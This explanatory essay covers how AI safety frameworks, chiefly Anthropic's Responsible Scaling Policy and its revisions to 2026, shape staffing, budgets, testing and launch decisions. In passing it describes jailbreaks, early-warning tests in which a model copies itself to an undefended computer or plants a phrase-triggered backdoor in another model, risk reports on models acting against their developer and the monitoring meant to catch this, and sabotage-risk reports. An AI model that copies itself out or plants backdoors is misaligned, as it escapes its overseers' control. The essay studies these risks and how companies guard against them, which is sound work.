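# How published safety frameworks affect staffing, budgets and planning inside AI companies

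## What a safety framework asks of a company

A safety framework is a document setting out in advance how an AI developer will handle models that become dangerous. The developer names abilities that would worry it, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, then states which safeguards a model with that ability needs and how the company will decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. No law required it to do so then, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts capabilities into levels such as High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

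Companies write safety frameworks partly for their own staff, though outsiders tend to read them as promises to the public. Explaining its February 2026 rewrite of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) listed its hopes for the original policy. The first was that it would serve as an "internal forcing function", an arrangement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Anthropic had hoped the RSP would compel it to treat important safeguards as conditions for training and launching new models, and that this would show a large and growing staff how much the safeguards mattered. Much of the work is unglamorous (locking down laptops, building filters, going through logs), and it competes with product work for staff, money, computing power and managers' attention. People disagree about whether a published framework can win safety work a larger share of these resources.

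### From threshold to decision

The RSP began as a set of if-then commitments. The company tests its models against capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must put stricter safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. Those safeguards become launch requirements, and someone with authority then decides whether to proceed.

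Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Since May 2025 it has applied ASL-3, which is stricter than ASL-2, to its more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the threshold behind ASL-3 as covering models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with catastrophic results.

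A user might coax a model with that ability into helping, or a thief might copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it with no safeguards. ASL-3 therefore covers both deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic runs classifiers, which are machine-learning models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. It exempts some trusted users from these filters, and it pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a request past them. For security, it controls who can reach the weights and by what route.

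The test is the hardest step to specify. Anthropic reported that by early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended. In doubtful cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In practice, a group of people inside the company has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, even if the threshold looks clear-cut on paper.

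Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to apply. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two ordinary years would. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a year at the threshold brings about an 81-fold gain, because the two years' gains multiply. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated an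 acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet". On 10 November Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company and a well-informed outsider can therefore have much the same figures and still need to argue about whether a threshold has been met.

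The decision step has changed more than the others. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the assessment also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

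### The RSP from 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed in that version to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

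Version 2.0 of the policy, dated 15 October 2024, made the testing requirements less specific. Anthropic had previously committed to tests specified in advance, but now committed to making an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic acknowledged some lapses in the first year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. That lapse was minor and self-reported, but it suggests that someone at the company was tracking the deadlines.

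In version 2.1 of its safety framework (31 March 2025), Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for automated AI research into two. Under version 2.2 (14 May 2025), ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 that same month.

In version 3.0, a rewrite dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and dropped its general commitment to pause. It also began publishing two regular documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company grades in public but does not treat as binding. The Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers Anthropic's models pose and the safeguards in force. The August *Risk Report* (2026), for instance,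 covers the chance that a model might act against the company's wishes and the monitoring meant to catch it.

Four smaller revisions came within five months. Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 (8 July) revised the automated-research threshold again. It also requires Anthropic to show the fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 appears to have remained in force into the autumn, since Zinner, writing on 12 November 2026, found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than the August Risk Report.

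None of this broke a rule, since Anthropic could always amend the policy, as an employee points out in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But any claim that "the RSP" made the company do something has to fit the version in force at the time, because the early 2025 text put a different kind of pressure on staff than the late 2026 text did.

### Who has to do the work

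A safety team could write most of a framework by itself, but it would need other departments to carry it out. On its Roadmap page, Anthropic describes goals that require people in many departments to coordinate across reporting lines, but it doesn't name the departments. The ASL-3 plans it published in October 2024, which it called non-binding, give a fair idea of which departments are involved.

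Security staff do the largest share of the work. They gather logs in one place, hire outside teams to attack the company's systems, and plant decoys that include fake model weights. Researchers' work becomes less convenient because their tools give them no direct access to the weights, and anyone who needs that access must give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The plan also affects employees outside AI research, since every employee's computer may run only approved software.

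Product engineers have to fit the classifiers into the service without making it slow, which is why Anthropic designed them to score an answer while Claude is still producing it. Customer support needs an answer for biologists who complain that their harmless questions were blocked, and someone has to vet the partners who ask for looser filters. The framework also affects lawyers' work on contracts. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their data, but the company acknowledged in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that extending the offer to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the RSP.

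A developer that runs its models on a cloud provider's machines depends on that provider's guards, administrators and software, and can change them only by negotiation. If it owns the data centres, it has to secure them itself. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its Roadmap because it was building more of its own.

Because a safety framework involves many people, a written list is a natural way to plan the work. In checklist planning, a company works backwards from a list of safeguards or goals, each with an owner and a test of completion. A security engineer can then cite the list when she asks another team for three weeks of its time.

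### What would count as an effect

An internal effect is a change in how a company uses its people, money, machines or authority that would not have happened as soon, or at all, without the framework. Six kinds are worth looking for, and some are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

| Effect | What would show it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | New hires for safeguards, or staff moved there from other teams | Job advertisements, staff profiles, company statements |
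| Budget | Money set aside for security, monitoring or outside testers | Hardly anything, unless the company publishes a figure |
| Computing power | Chips that run classifiers and safety tests when they could be training models or serving customers | Company statements; sometimes technical papers |
| Place on team roadmaps | A dated safeguard task in the plans of a team outside the safety group | Published goals, but not the internal plans beneath them |
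| Reporting lines | A named executive who answers for safeguards and has access to the board | The text of the policy, though not how much weight the post carries |
| Power to delay a launch | A case in which a missing safeguard held up training or release | Announced delays; quiet ones leave no trace |

Several of these appeared together at the end of November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. All of this comes from Amodei, and outsiders have no direct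 way to count the employees who moved.

Even if every figure is right, the cause of the delay remains uncertain. Amodei said that no security incident caused it and that the company had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. A chief executive can raise a standard without a published policy. Crediting the RSP would take more evidence, such as a requirement that predates the decision or staff who cite the document when they argue for the delay.

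The table also covers only inputs and the authority to direct them, which don't guarantee results. A company can hire fifty security engineers and still have its model weights stolen. Anthropic's Roadmap has included goals for both inputs and results. One input goal, from February 2026, was to launch "moonshot" security research projects by 1 April, and Anthropic marked it complete once it had picked two and started work. Another goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. In October, Anthropic reported that it had tested its automated system on eight questions against three generations of classifiers, and that the system had equalled or beaten the best human entry in all 24 pairings. This is much closer to a result, although Anthropic designed and scored the test itself,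 and finding jailbreaks doesn't fix them. A figure in Amodei's announcement, more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed, falls somewhere between an input and a result, since it doesn't show how many issues remain.

Scholars of organisations use the term "decoupling" for when an organisation adopts a policy but does not act on it, or acts on it faithfully but does not get the result it wanted. Either could happen at an AI developer, and outsiders can find it hard to tell either one from success.

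People disagree about what the frameworks achieve in practice. Some think a framework moves staff and money when it contains requirements that can block a launch, because the company then cannot postpone the safeguard without postponing the product. Others, now including Anthropic, think a company can create that pressure by publishing ambitious but reachable goals and publicly grading its progress, without binding itself to conditions it may be unable to meet alone. Sceptics think a published policy changes little by itself, and that companies pay for the safeguards they would have wanted anyway.

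## The case for requirements that can block a launch

The argument for putting launch requirements in a safety framework is mostly about money. A security team that asks for ten more engineers usually competes for budget with a product team that can promise revenue. But if the company can't release its next model until the security work is done, those ten engineers become part of the cost of the release, and the product team has its own reason to want them.

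Anthropic made this argument when it announced the RSP in September 2023, writing that its duty to pause "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them would let it go on to train more capable models. It compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a new design. The comparison is fair with respect to the incentive, since a manufacturer that can't sell a plane until it passes its tests will pay for the engineering needed to pass. But Anthropic would judge its own results, while an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator.

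METR, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

Under version 1.0 of the RSP, a missing safeguard could stop work at two points. Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained a model that needed it, and ASL-3 protections against misuse before anyone used the model, including its own staff. This gave the people who train models a reason to care about security and the people who sell them a reason to care about filters. The release rule also required leading experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying, and failing, to get seriously harmful help from the model. Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model,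 so writing the next part of the policy was a requirement too.

### Two accounts from inside Anthropic

Six weeks after the RSP took effect, Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, told other companies considering one that their executives had to be deeply involved. He had spent 10–20% of his own time on the RSP for three months, writing several drafts from scratch, and one of his co-founders had spent 50%. Together, that is about two months of one person's full-time work, which is not much for a company. Amodei thought this involvement showed employees that the leadership was serious. Engineers who know that the chief executive drafted the rule himself have less reason to assume that he will ignore it.

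He also advised companies to make the safeguards requirements for products and research, so they would shape each team's roadmap and expansion plans. He said staff should expect a missed RSP deadline to affect whether the company could keep training models and ship products on time. At Anthropic, he said, several teams had "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 safeguards before the company had a model that needed them. He named security, trust and safety (which deals with misuse by customers), red teaming (which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses) and interpretability (which studies how models work internally).

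Amodei gave no numbers for this hiring, and his audience included governments he hoped would build on the RSP. Six weeks is also too short to recruit many specialists, so some of the hiring probably began while he was still drafting the policy, or was still only planned. Interpretability is a slightly odd inclusion, since Amodei expected a detailed understanding of a model's inner workings to become necessary at ASL-4, one level later. His remarks are good evidence of how he wanted the RSP to work, but weaker evidence of how many people it brought in.

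Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, described the same incentive in a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The rule could stop the work of his team of more than 40 people, and he pointed out that designing the RSP wasn't his job. He said that safety teams were now "under the same pressure as our product teams", because a model that reached ASL-3 could earn nothing until Anthropic could deploy it safely. He liked that the rule measured success, so a company that spent a set amount on safety, or tried hard, could still be barred from launching.

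Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether this had really changed the culture. Joseph said it had. About once a week, for example, someone from a safety team asked him when Anthropic would reach ASL-3. Their deadline would arrive when the models reached a certain capability. Nobody knew when that would be, but Joseph was best placed to guess because he was training the models. He also said that 8% of Anthropic's staff worked on security.

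Joseph's own team felt this pressure too. While Anthropic was training Claude 3, released in 2024, all of his team's planning depended on whether the model passed its safety tests. Some tests had to take place partway through training, so his team had to coordinate with the testers to avoid stopping an expensive run because the tests weren't ready. Anthropic's capabilities teams, which normally work to improve models' abilities, also put a lot of effort into the tests. Joseph thought the computing cost was fairly low and most of the expense was staff time.

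In his view, the rule also made agreement easier inside a company. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help build a biological weapon can still agree that the company should take precautions if a test shows a model doing so. Sceptics and worriers can then sign the same policy, though they may still disagree about how many people to hire this year, because a sceptic expects the condition never to be met.

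### Planning backwards from a capability

Joseph answered the worry about last-minute scrambling by saying that companies routinely plan ahead for commercial goals. A safety team can use the same methods, but it has to start with a forecast instead of the date a product team would have.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic internally forecast before each training run what the model would be able to do, including how likely it was to reach the next ASL. The forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board and did not bind anyone. They also could not be precise. Amodei told the summit that AI's general improvement was predictable but that the arrival of a specific skill was very hard to predict. A useful forecast therefore gives a range of dates with a probability for each.

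The safeguards then become a checklist. The ASL-3 list in version 1.0 included keeping records of users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days, restricting knowledge of training techniques to people who needed it, and monitoring the company's own use of its models. Managers then have to estimate how long each item will take. An experienced engineer can do this for the record-keeping, but nobody can say with much confidence how long it will take to build a filter that expert attackers can't beat. Amodei said in 2023 that building one would require research breakthroughs.

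By comparing the estimate with the forecast, managers learn roughly how many people they need and when. They have to start hiring early, because recruiting a security engineer takes months and the new engineer then has to learn the company's systems. In September 2023 Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two", and it activated ASL-3 about 20 months later. Managers who waited for a test result before hiring would have started far too late, but those who planned around the forecast would have had roughly the time they expected.

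If a team falls behind, someone has to tell the people who can reassign staff. Version 1.0 gave that task to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter, or sooner if something had gone badly wrong, and list any deficiencies. A launch requirement gives the officer more leverage, because a late safeguard then delays the product.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay before release. Having money in reserve strengthens the incentive by making the company more likely to carry out its threat to stop, but weakens it by making a stop less damaging.

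### Early-warning tests and the buffer

A team whose deadline has no set date needs warning before it arrives. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Joseph described two sets of lines. Red lines are the abilities that would be dangerous, such as spreading across the internet while people try to stop it. Yellow lines are much easier tests that a model should be able to pass well before it reaches a red line. In 2024 the yellow lines included a model copying itself to a computer with no defences, and altering another language model so that a certain phrase would trigger hidden behaviour.

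In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. To leave a safety margin, Anthropic aimed for tests that a model would pass at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

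Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the tests should raise the alarm at 100. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units, find no warning signs, and don't test it again until 396, almost four times the alarm point. Effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching 600, so training could continue while staff study the results.

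How much time this gives depends on the speed of progress. Amodei told the summit that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold a year. If effective compute grew at that rate, a sixfold increase would take about ten months, and the last factor of 1.5 would take a little over two months. Better training methods would shorten both periods. The warning could be shorter within a single training run, because if the run uses chips at a steady rate, the total compute it has used grows by a factor of 1.5 over its final third. Joseph said it would be "really scary" if the gap were only a week of training, but he believed Anthropic had left itself time to adjust.

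Joseph also admitted that nobody really knew how far apart the yellow and red lines were. Wiblin raised the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism that the margin between fourfold testing and a sixfold buffer was too thin if a model improved suddenly or the testers had underestimated it. Joseph called the size a judgement call. He said the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 had been bigger than the allowed interval, so the company had a feel for how large an improvement it was permitting between tests. The clearest sign that the buffer was too small would be a model that went far past the yellow line when its predecessor had not reached it, and by then the model might already be dangerous.

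Preparing early lets Anthropic keep training after a test suggests that a model may be close to the next threshold, because it can switch on safeguards that are already in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, version 1.0 of its policy required staff to stop training and check whether the model was in fact close. If the test had been too sensitive, they could write a better one and amend the policy before they started again. If the model was close, they had to wait for the safeguards. If it had already passed the threshold, they had to lock down the weights immediately, and the chief executive and the head of security would help decide whether to delete them. Wiblin had heard $100 million suggested as the cost of training a leading model in 2024. A company with that much at stake would probably pay for a few security engineers to avoid the risk of having to lock down and delete a model.

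### An invented staffing example

This example uses invented figures to show how strong the incentive could be. If a company's next model reaches a capability threshold, the company can't release it without a safeguard that takes 120 engineer-months to build. The company estimates a 25% chance that the model will reach the threshold in month 6, a 50% chance in month 12 and a 25% chance in month 18. Each month of delay costs $50 million.

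With ten engineers, the work takes until month 12, which is also when the threshold arrives on average. There is a one-in-four chance that the work finishes six months late, which would cost $300 million, so the expected delay is 1.5 months and the expected loss is $75 million. Finishing early earns nothing to offset that loss, so a manager who plans around the average would overlook it.

| | Ten engineers | Twenty engineers |
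|---|---|---|
| Work finished | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| Delay if the threshold arrives in month 6 | 6 months | None |
| Delay if it arrives in month 12 or 18 | None | None |
| Expected delay | 1.5 months | None |
| Expected loss from delay | $75 million | None |
| Extra staff cost | None | $2.5 million |

Adding ten engineers for six months removes the delay and costs $2.5 million, at about $500,000 a year each. That figure overstates the cost, because the original ten engineers would be free for other work from month 6.

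If staff think the leadership will waive the rule four times in five, the expected loss falls to $15 million, which is still six times the cost of the new engineers. The hiring pays for itself as long as there is more than a one-in-thirty chance that the company will hold to the rule. A sceptic about AI risk might also decide to hire. Suppose the sceptic is sure the company will hold to the rule, but sees only a 1% chance of reaching the threshold in month 6 and no chance of reaching it between then and month 12. The expected loss without the extra engineers is then $3 million, which is still more than they cost. If the sceptic also expected four waivers in five, the expected loss would drop to $600,000 and hiring would no longer be worthwhile.

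In practice, twenty people rarely finish in half the time that ten would take, because the newcomers need training and everyone spends longer coordinating. If the larger team needed nine months, the new engineers would cost $3.75 million and save $37.5 million, so hiring them would still be worthwhile. The $50 million a month may be too high if customers wait for the model and buy it later, or too low if they move to a rival for good, but it is plausible for a large developer. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a May 2025 article for TIME, Perrigo put Anthropic's revenue from Claude at over $2 billion a year, or about $170 million a month. Perrigo also reported Anthropic's argument that the RSP gave it an economic reason to finish safeguards in time, since it might otherwise lose customers. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told him that Anthropic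 was trying to be "proactively prepared" so that customers would not be affected.

If the company has no launch requirement, the model can reach the threshold in month 6 and still go on sale on schedule, even with the safeguard unfinished. Spending the $2.5 million therefore saves no revenue. Managers might still hire the engineers because they fear a lawsuit or a scandal, or because they don't want to help a terrorist. But they would have to compete with every other team that wants the money, and they couldn't argue that the launch depends on it.

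### What has to be true for this to work

The example assumes that people in the company think the rule might be enforced. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Joseph said he would refuse to train a model in breach of the RSP, and that his team would refuse if he asked them to. The board had passed the policy, so nobody could set it aside on a whim. Wiblin replied that formal authority had mattered less than expected at OpenAI, where the nonprofit board was in effect overruled when it acted on its concerns. Joseph agreed that a company needs a culture in which people care about the rule.

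Staff who would refuse to break a rule in secret may still accept an open change to it, and Anthropic later dropped the pause commitment through such a change. Earlier versions also had exceptions. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. Under the May 2025 version, if Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime, so a missing safeguard did not automatically stop everything. As Perrigo noted, Anthropic would face no outside penalty for breaking the policy, apart from possible damage to its reputation.

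The money at stake can also work against the rule. An executive who faces a $75 million loss can hire engineers, but she can also argue that the test was too sensitive or that the safeguard is already good enough. Competition makes both arguments more tempting, because customers who can't get a new model from one company may buy from another. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, written by an employee, describes strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. A launch requirement therefore works best when delivering the safeguard takes less money and effort than arguing that no more work is needed.

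An unclear test would make excuses easier, but Anthropic partly addresses this by applying safeguards in doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the RSP required this for any model, such as Claude Opus 4, that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. When doubt counts against a launch, a team has reason to prepare even for an ambiguous result. Much then depends on how the company handles doubt in each case. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but acknowledged that this was difficult to rule out with confidence.

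Doubt also can't protect a company when a test wrongly finds no dangerous abilities. Joseph's biggest reservation about the RSP was that testers might not try hard enough, or skilfully enough, to bring out those abilities. He wanted Anthropic's best researchers to do the testing. They are also among the people who most want the model to succeed, so the company has to rely on their good faith where a poor effort would be hardest to notice.

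Finally, extra staff have to be able to finish the work in time. If no number of engineers could build the safeguard in the example, hiring ten more wouldn't shorten the delay, and there would be no commercial case for hiring them. Wiblin thought this could happen with security. At higher levels, he said, Anthropic might have to protect its weights from the best hackers working for Russia or China, which nobody knew how to do. Joseph answered that the company should then pause, put all its effort into safety and security, and bring in outside experts. If that failed, he said, it should warn governments and other companies that the danger was close. Wiblin asked what would happen if the warning changed nothing and less careful rivals carried on for months or years. Joseph said that companies face many risks of failure, and that Anthropic had added another by tying its commercial success to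 its safeguards.

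## The case for public goals a company can reach

Holden Karnofsky thinks a published policy can bring staff and money to safety work without a threat to stop anything. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on its RSP, and led the rewrite that became version 3.0. He gave his reasons in *responsible scaling policy v3*, which he published the same day as the rewrite and described as his own view. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president and a co-founder.

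Karnofsky agrees with Nick Joseph that the old RSP made Anthropic work harder on safeguards, but he gives a different reason. Joseph thought safety teams felt pressure because a missing safeguard could stop training and sales. Karnofsky doesn't believe that people at Anthropic ever put the safeguards ahead of everything else. He thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that its leaders had publicly declared a goal, and knew that their colleagues knew it too. Anyone who endangered the goal would face objections and might have to answer to someone senior. An engineer who privately doubts that a filter is worth the trouble can't easily refuse to help build it once the chief executive has publicly said the company will.

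Karnofsky says this was the intention from the start. A company that has called a safeguard necessary will be embarrassed to go without it, whether or not the company would really stop training. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause, under which a developer could carry on if its rivals' models posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, provided it said so openly. But a commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the RSP bound the company to a mast. If many employees believed that, fear of a pause may have produced some of the effort that Karnofsky attributes to common knowledge.

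### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works as a forcing function when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. Seven months earlier, he had told 80,000 Hours that the pressure worked best with commitments that were "tough and ambitious but doable".

A goal is ambitious if the company wouldn't reach it through the work it would do anyway. A goal it has already reached gives managers no reason to hire. Making Claude's filters hard to jailbreak was ambitious in this sense, since Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without something like the RSP. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard had to stop technically sophisticated employees who were allowed to use the model weights. If it didn't, the goal wasn't ambitious, since Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met it even without one of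 its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

A goal is achievable if the people doing the work can finish it in the time they have, at a cost the company will accept. The jailbreak filters also met this condition, although Karnofsky admits that this became clear only in hindsight. He thinks the stricter reading of ASL-3 security did not meet it, because Anthropic could not realistically have stopped sophisticated insiders in the time available. Anthropic ended the disagreement in May 2025 by changing the standard so that it no longer covered those insiders.

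A robustly beneficial goal still looks worthwhile if circumstances change, or if staff ask what else they could have done with the time. General improvements to security are a good example, because they help against many kinds of attacker. Karnofsky is less sure about protecting model weights from a lone bioterrorist. He told 80,000 Hours that such a person would have to steal the weights, retrain the model and then run it, and that anyone with the resources to do all that would probably have an easier way to cause harm. He still considers the security of model weights extremely important, but he thinks the early policies overemphasised it for this threat.

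The early RSP started instead from the safeguards that would make the risk low, and made those the goal whether or not anyone knew how to build them. Karnofsky had supported this approach in 2023. He assumed that companies would object to anything impossible, that some seemingly impossible things would turn out to be possible, and that everyone could revise the policies later. He didn't expect revision to be so difficult, or so many people to treat a change as a betrayal.

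If a company bases its goals on what its staff can achieve, it can reach them all and still have a dangerous model. Karnofsky accepts this, and has never thought that voluntary policies could make the risk very low by themselves. He wants policies that reduce risk the most relative to the trouble they cause the business, partly because he fears that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn colleagues against safety work.

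### Preparing for ASL-4

Karnofsky's main evidence against unreachable goals is Anthropic's attempt to prepare for ASL-4. The company had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, but he says people generally understood that they would involve protecting the model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps preventing those hackers from jailbreaking the models. The requirements would apply when a model reached CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, or AI R&D-5, the higher of two thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach these abilities within two years.

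Karnofsky saw only two ways to be ready by then. Anthropic could pause development, possibly for years, or it could prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for instance by offering its models only in very limited settings. He thought either would be a mistake while other developers kept developing theirs.

The ASL-3 work had given people a list of things to build. For ASL-4, he says, the goals were "daunting and abstract", and the urgency and focus disappeared. Staff could try long shots, which might produce extremely strong safeguards but would probably waste a lot of effort. Or they could improve security in small steps and hope that a government-imposed pause or slower AI progress would keep the requirements from applying soon. Neither plan gives a manager many specific tasks to assign. She can ask someone to centralise the company's logs by June, but she can't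 sensibly ask one team to make the company safe from a foreign intelligence service by then.

The ASL-4 requirements also made it harder to assess the models honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, its policy would call for it to pause or slow down alone, which would do the company great harm. Karnofsky expected little public benefit from this, because the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to stop. He therefore felt a lot of pressure to judge that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track, since only a favourable assessment could avoid the delay when engineers couldn't build a safeguard in time.

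Karnofsky considers the resulting judgements reasonable, but a critic replied that the pressure itself cast doubt on the company's ability to govern itself. In the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit being wrong, not pressure from executives. Outsiders can't easily check this, and the people who wrote the assessments may not have known how much the pressure affected them.

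The AI R&D-4 threshold had milder consequences. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from models that pursue aims of their own and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but was unsure enough to publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because a company can finish a report, doubt led to more work in this case. That fits Karnofsky's argument well, although writing a report takes far fewer resources than securing a company against spies.

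His account leaves open whether ASL-4 failed because it was too hard or too vague. Anthropic chose to leave the level undefined. A detailed standard with intermediate steps might have kept people focused even if they could not reach the last one. The company's best-known evidence that the higher levels were impossible also applies mainly to ASL-5. Anthropic quoted the research organisation RAND, which had described its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. According to GovAI, the ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, one level lower.

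Staff could also disagree about what was possible. The commenter who recalled the talk of a mast said that Anthropic employees had insisted the company was on track to withstand state-backed hackers, and had dismissed warnings that it couldn't. This is one critic's memory of private conversations, but if it is accurate, some people inside Anthropic badly misjudged what the company could achieve. A company has to judge this well to set goals it can reach.

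### The staffing example with a harder safeguard

The invented company in the previous section needed a safeguard that took 120 engineer-months to build. Suppose it now needs one that takes 1,200, and it can recruit at most twenty suitable engineers. The other figures stay the same: the model reaches the threshold in month 12 on average, each month of delay costs $50 million, and ten extra engineers cost $5 million a year.

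Ten engineers would now need ten years, and twenty would need five. If the company waited for the safeguard, the larger team would cut the expected delay from 108 months to 48 and save $3 billion, for about $25 million in extra pay. The case for hiring is stronger than before if the company waits, but nobody there would believe that it was going to keep its new model off the market for four years.

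| | Ten engineers | Twenty engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Work finished | Month 120 | Month 60 |
| Expected loss if the company waits for the safeguard | $5.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Expected loss if it changes the rule after six months of delay | $300 million | $300 million |
| Expected loss if it changes the rule at once | None | None |
| Extra staff cost | None | $5 million a year |

If the company changes the rule as soon as the model reaches the threshold, it loses no money, so the extra engineers save it none. A more principled company might hold out for six months first and lose $300 million. The extra engineers wouldn't reduce that loss, because the safeguard would still be years from completion with either team. In the original example, even a one-in-thirty chance that the company would keep to the rule justified hiring. With the harder safeguard, hiring would be justified only if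 the company were willing to wait almost until the work was finished.

A manager could still use the ten engineers to build something smaller that made the model safer. But she can't use the launch requirement to argue for them, because a partial safeguard isn't enough for a launch. Karnofsky proposes setting the public goal at a part of the work that people can finish.

### What version 3.0 changed

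In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find the higher safeguards very hard to achieve. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the RSP's purpose. Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the policy's design. He says the change did not come from a new belief that today's models are highly dangerous or from a recent loss of hope in regulation.

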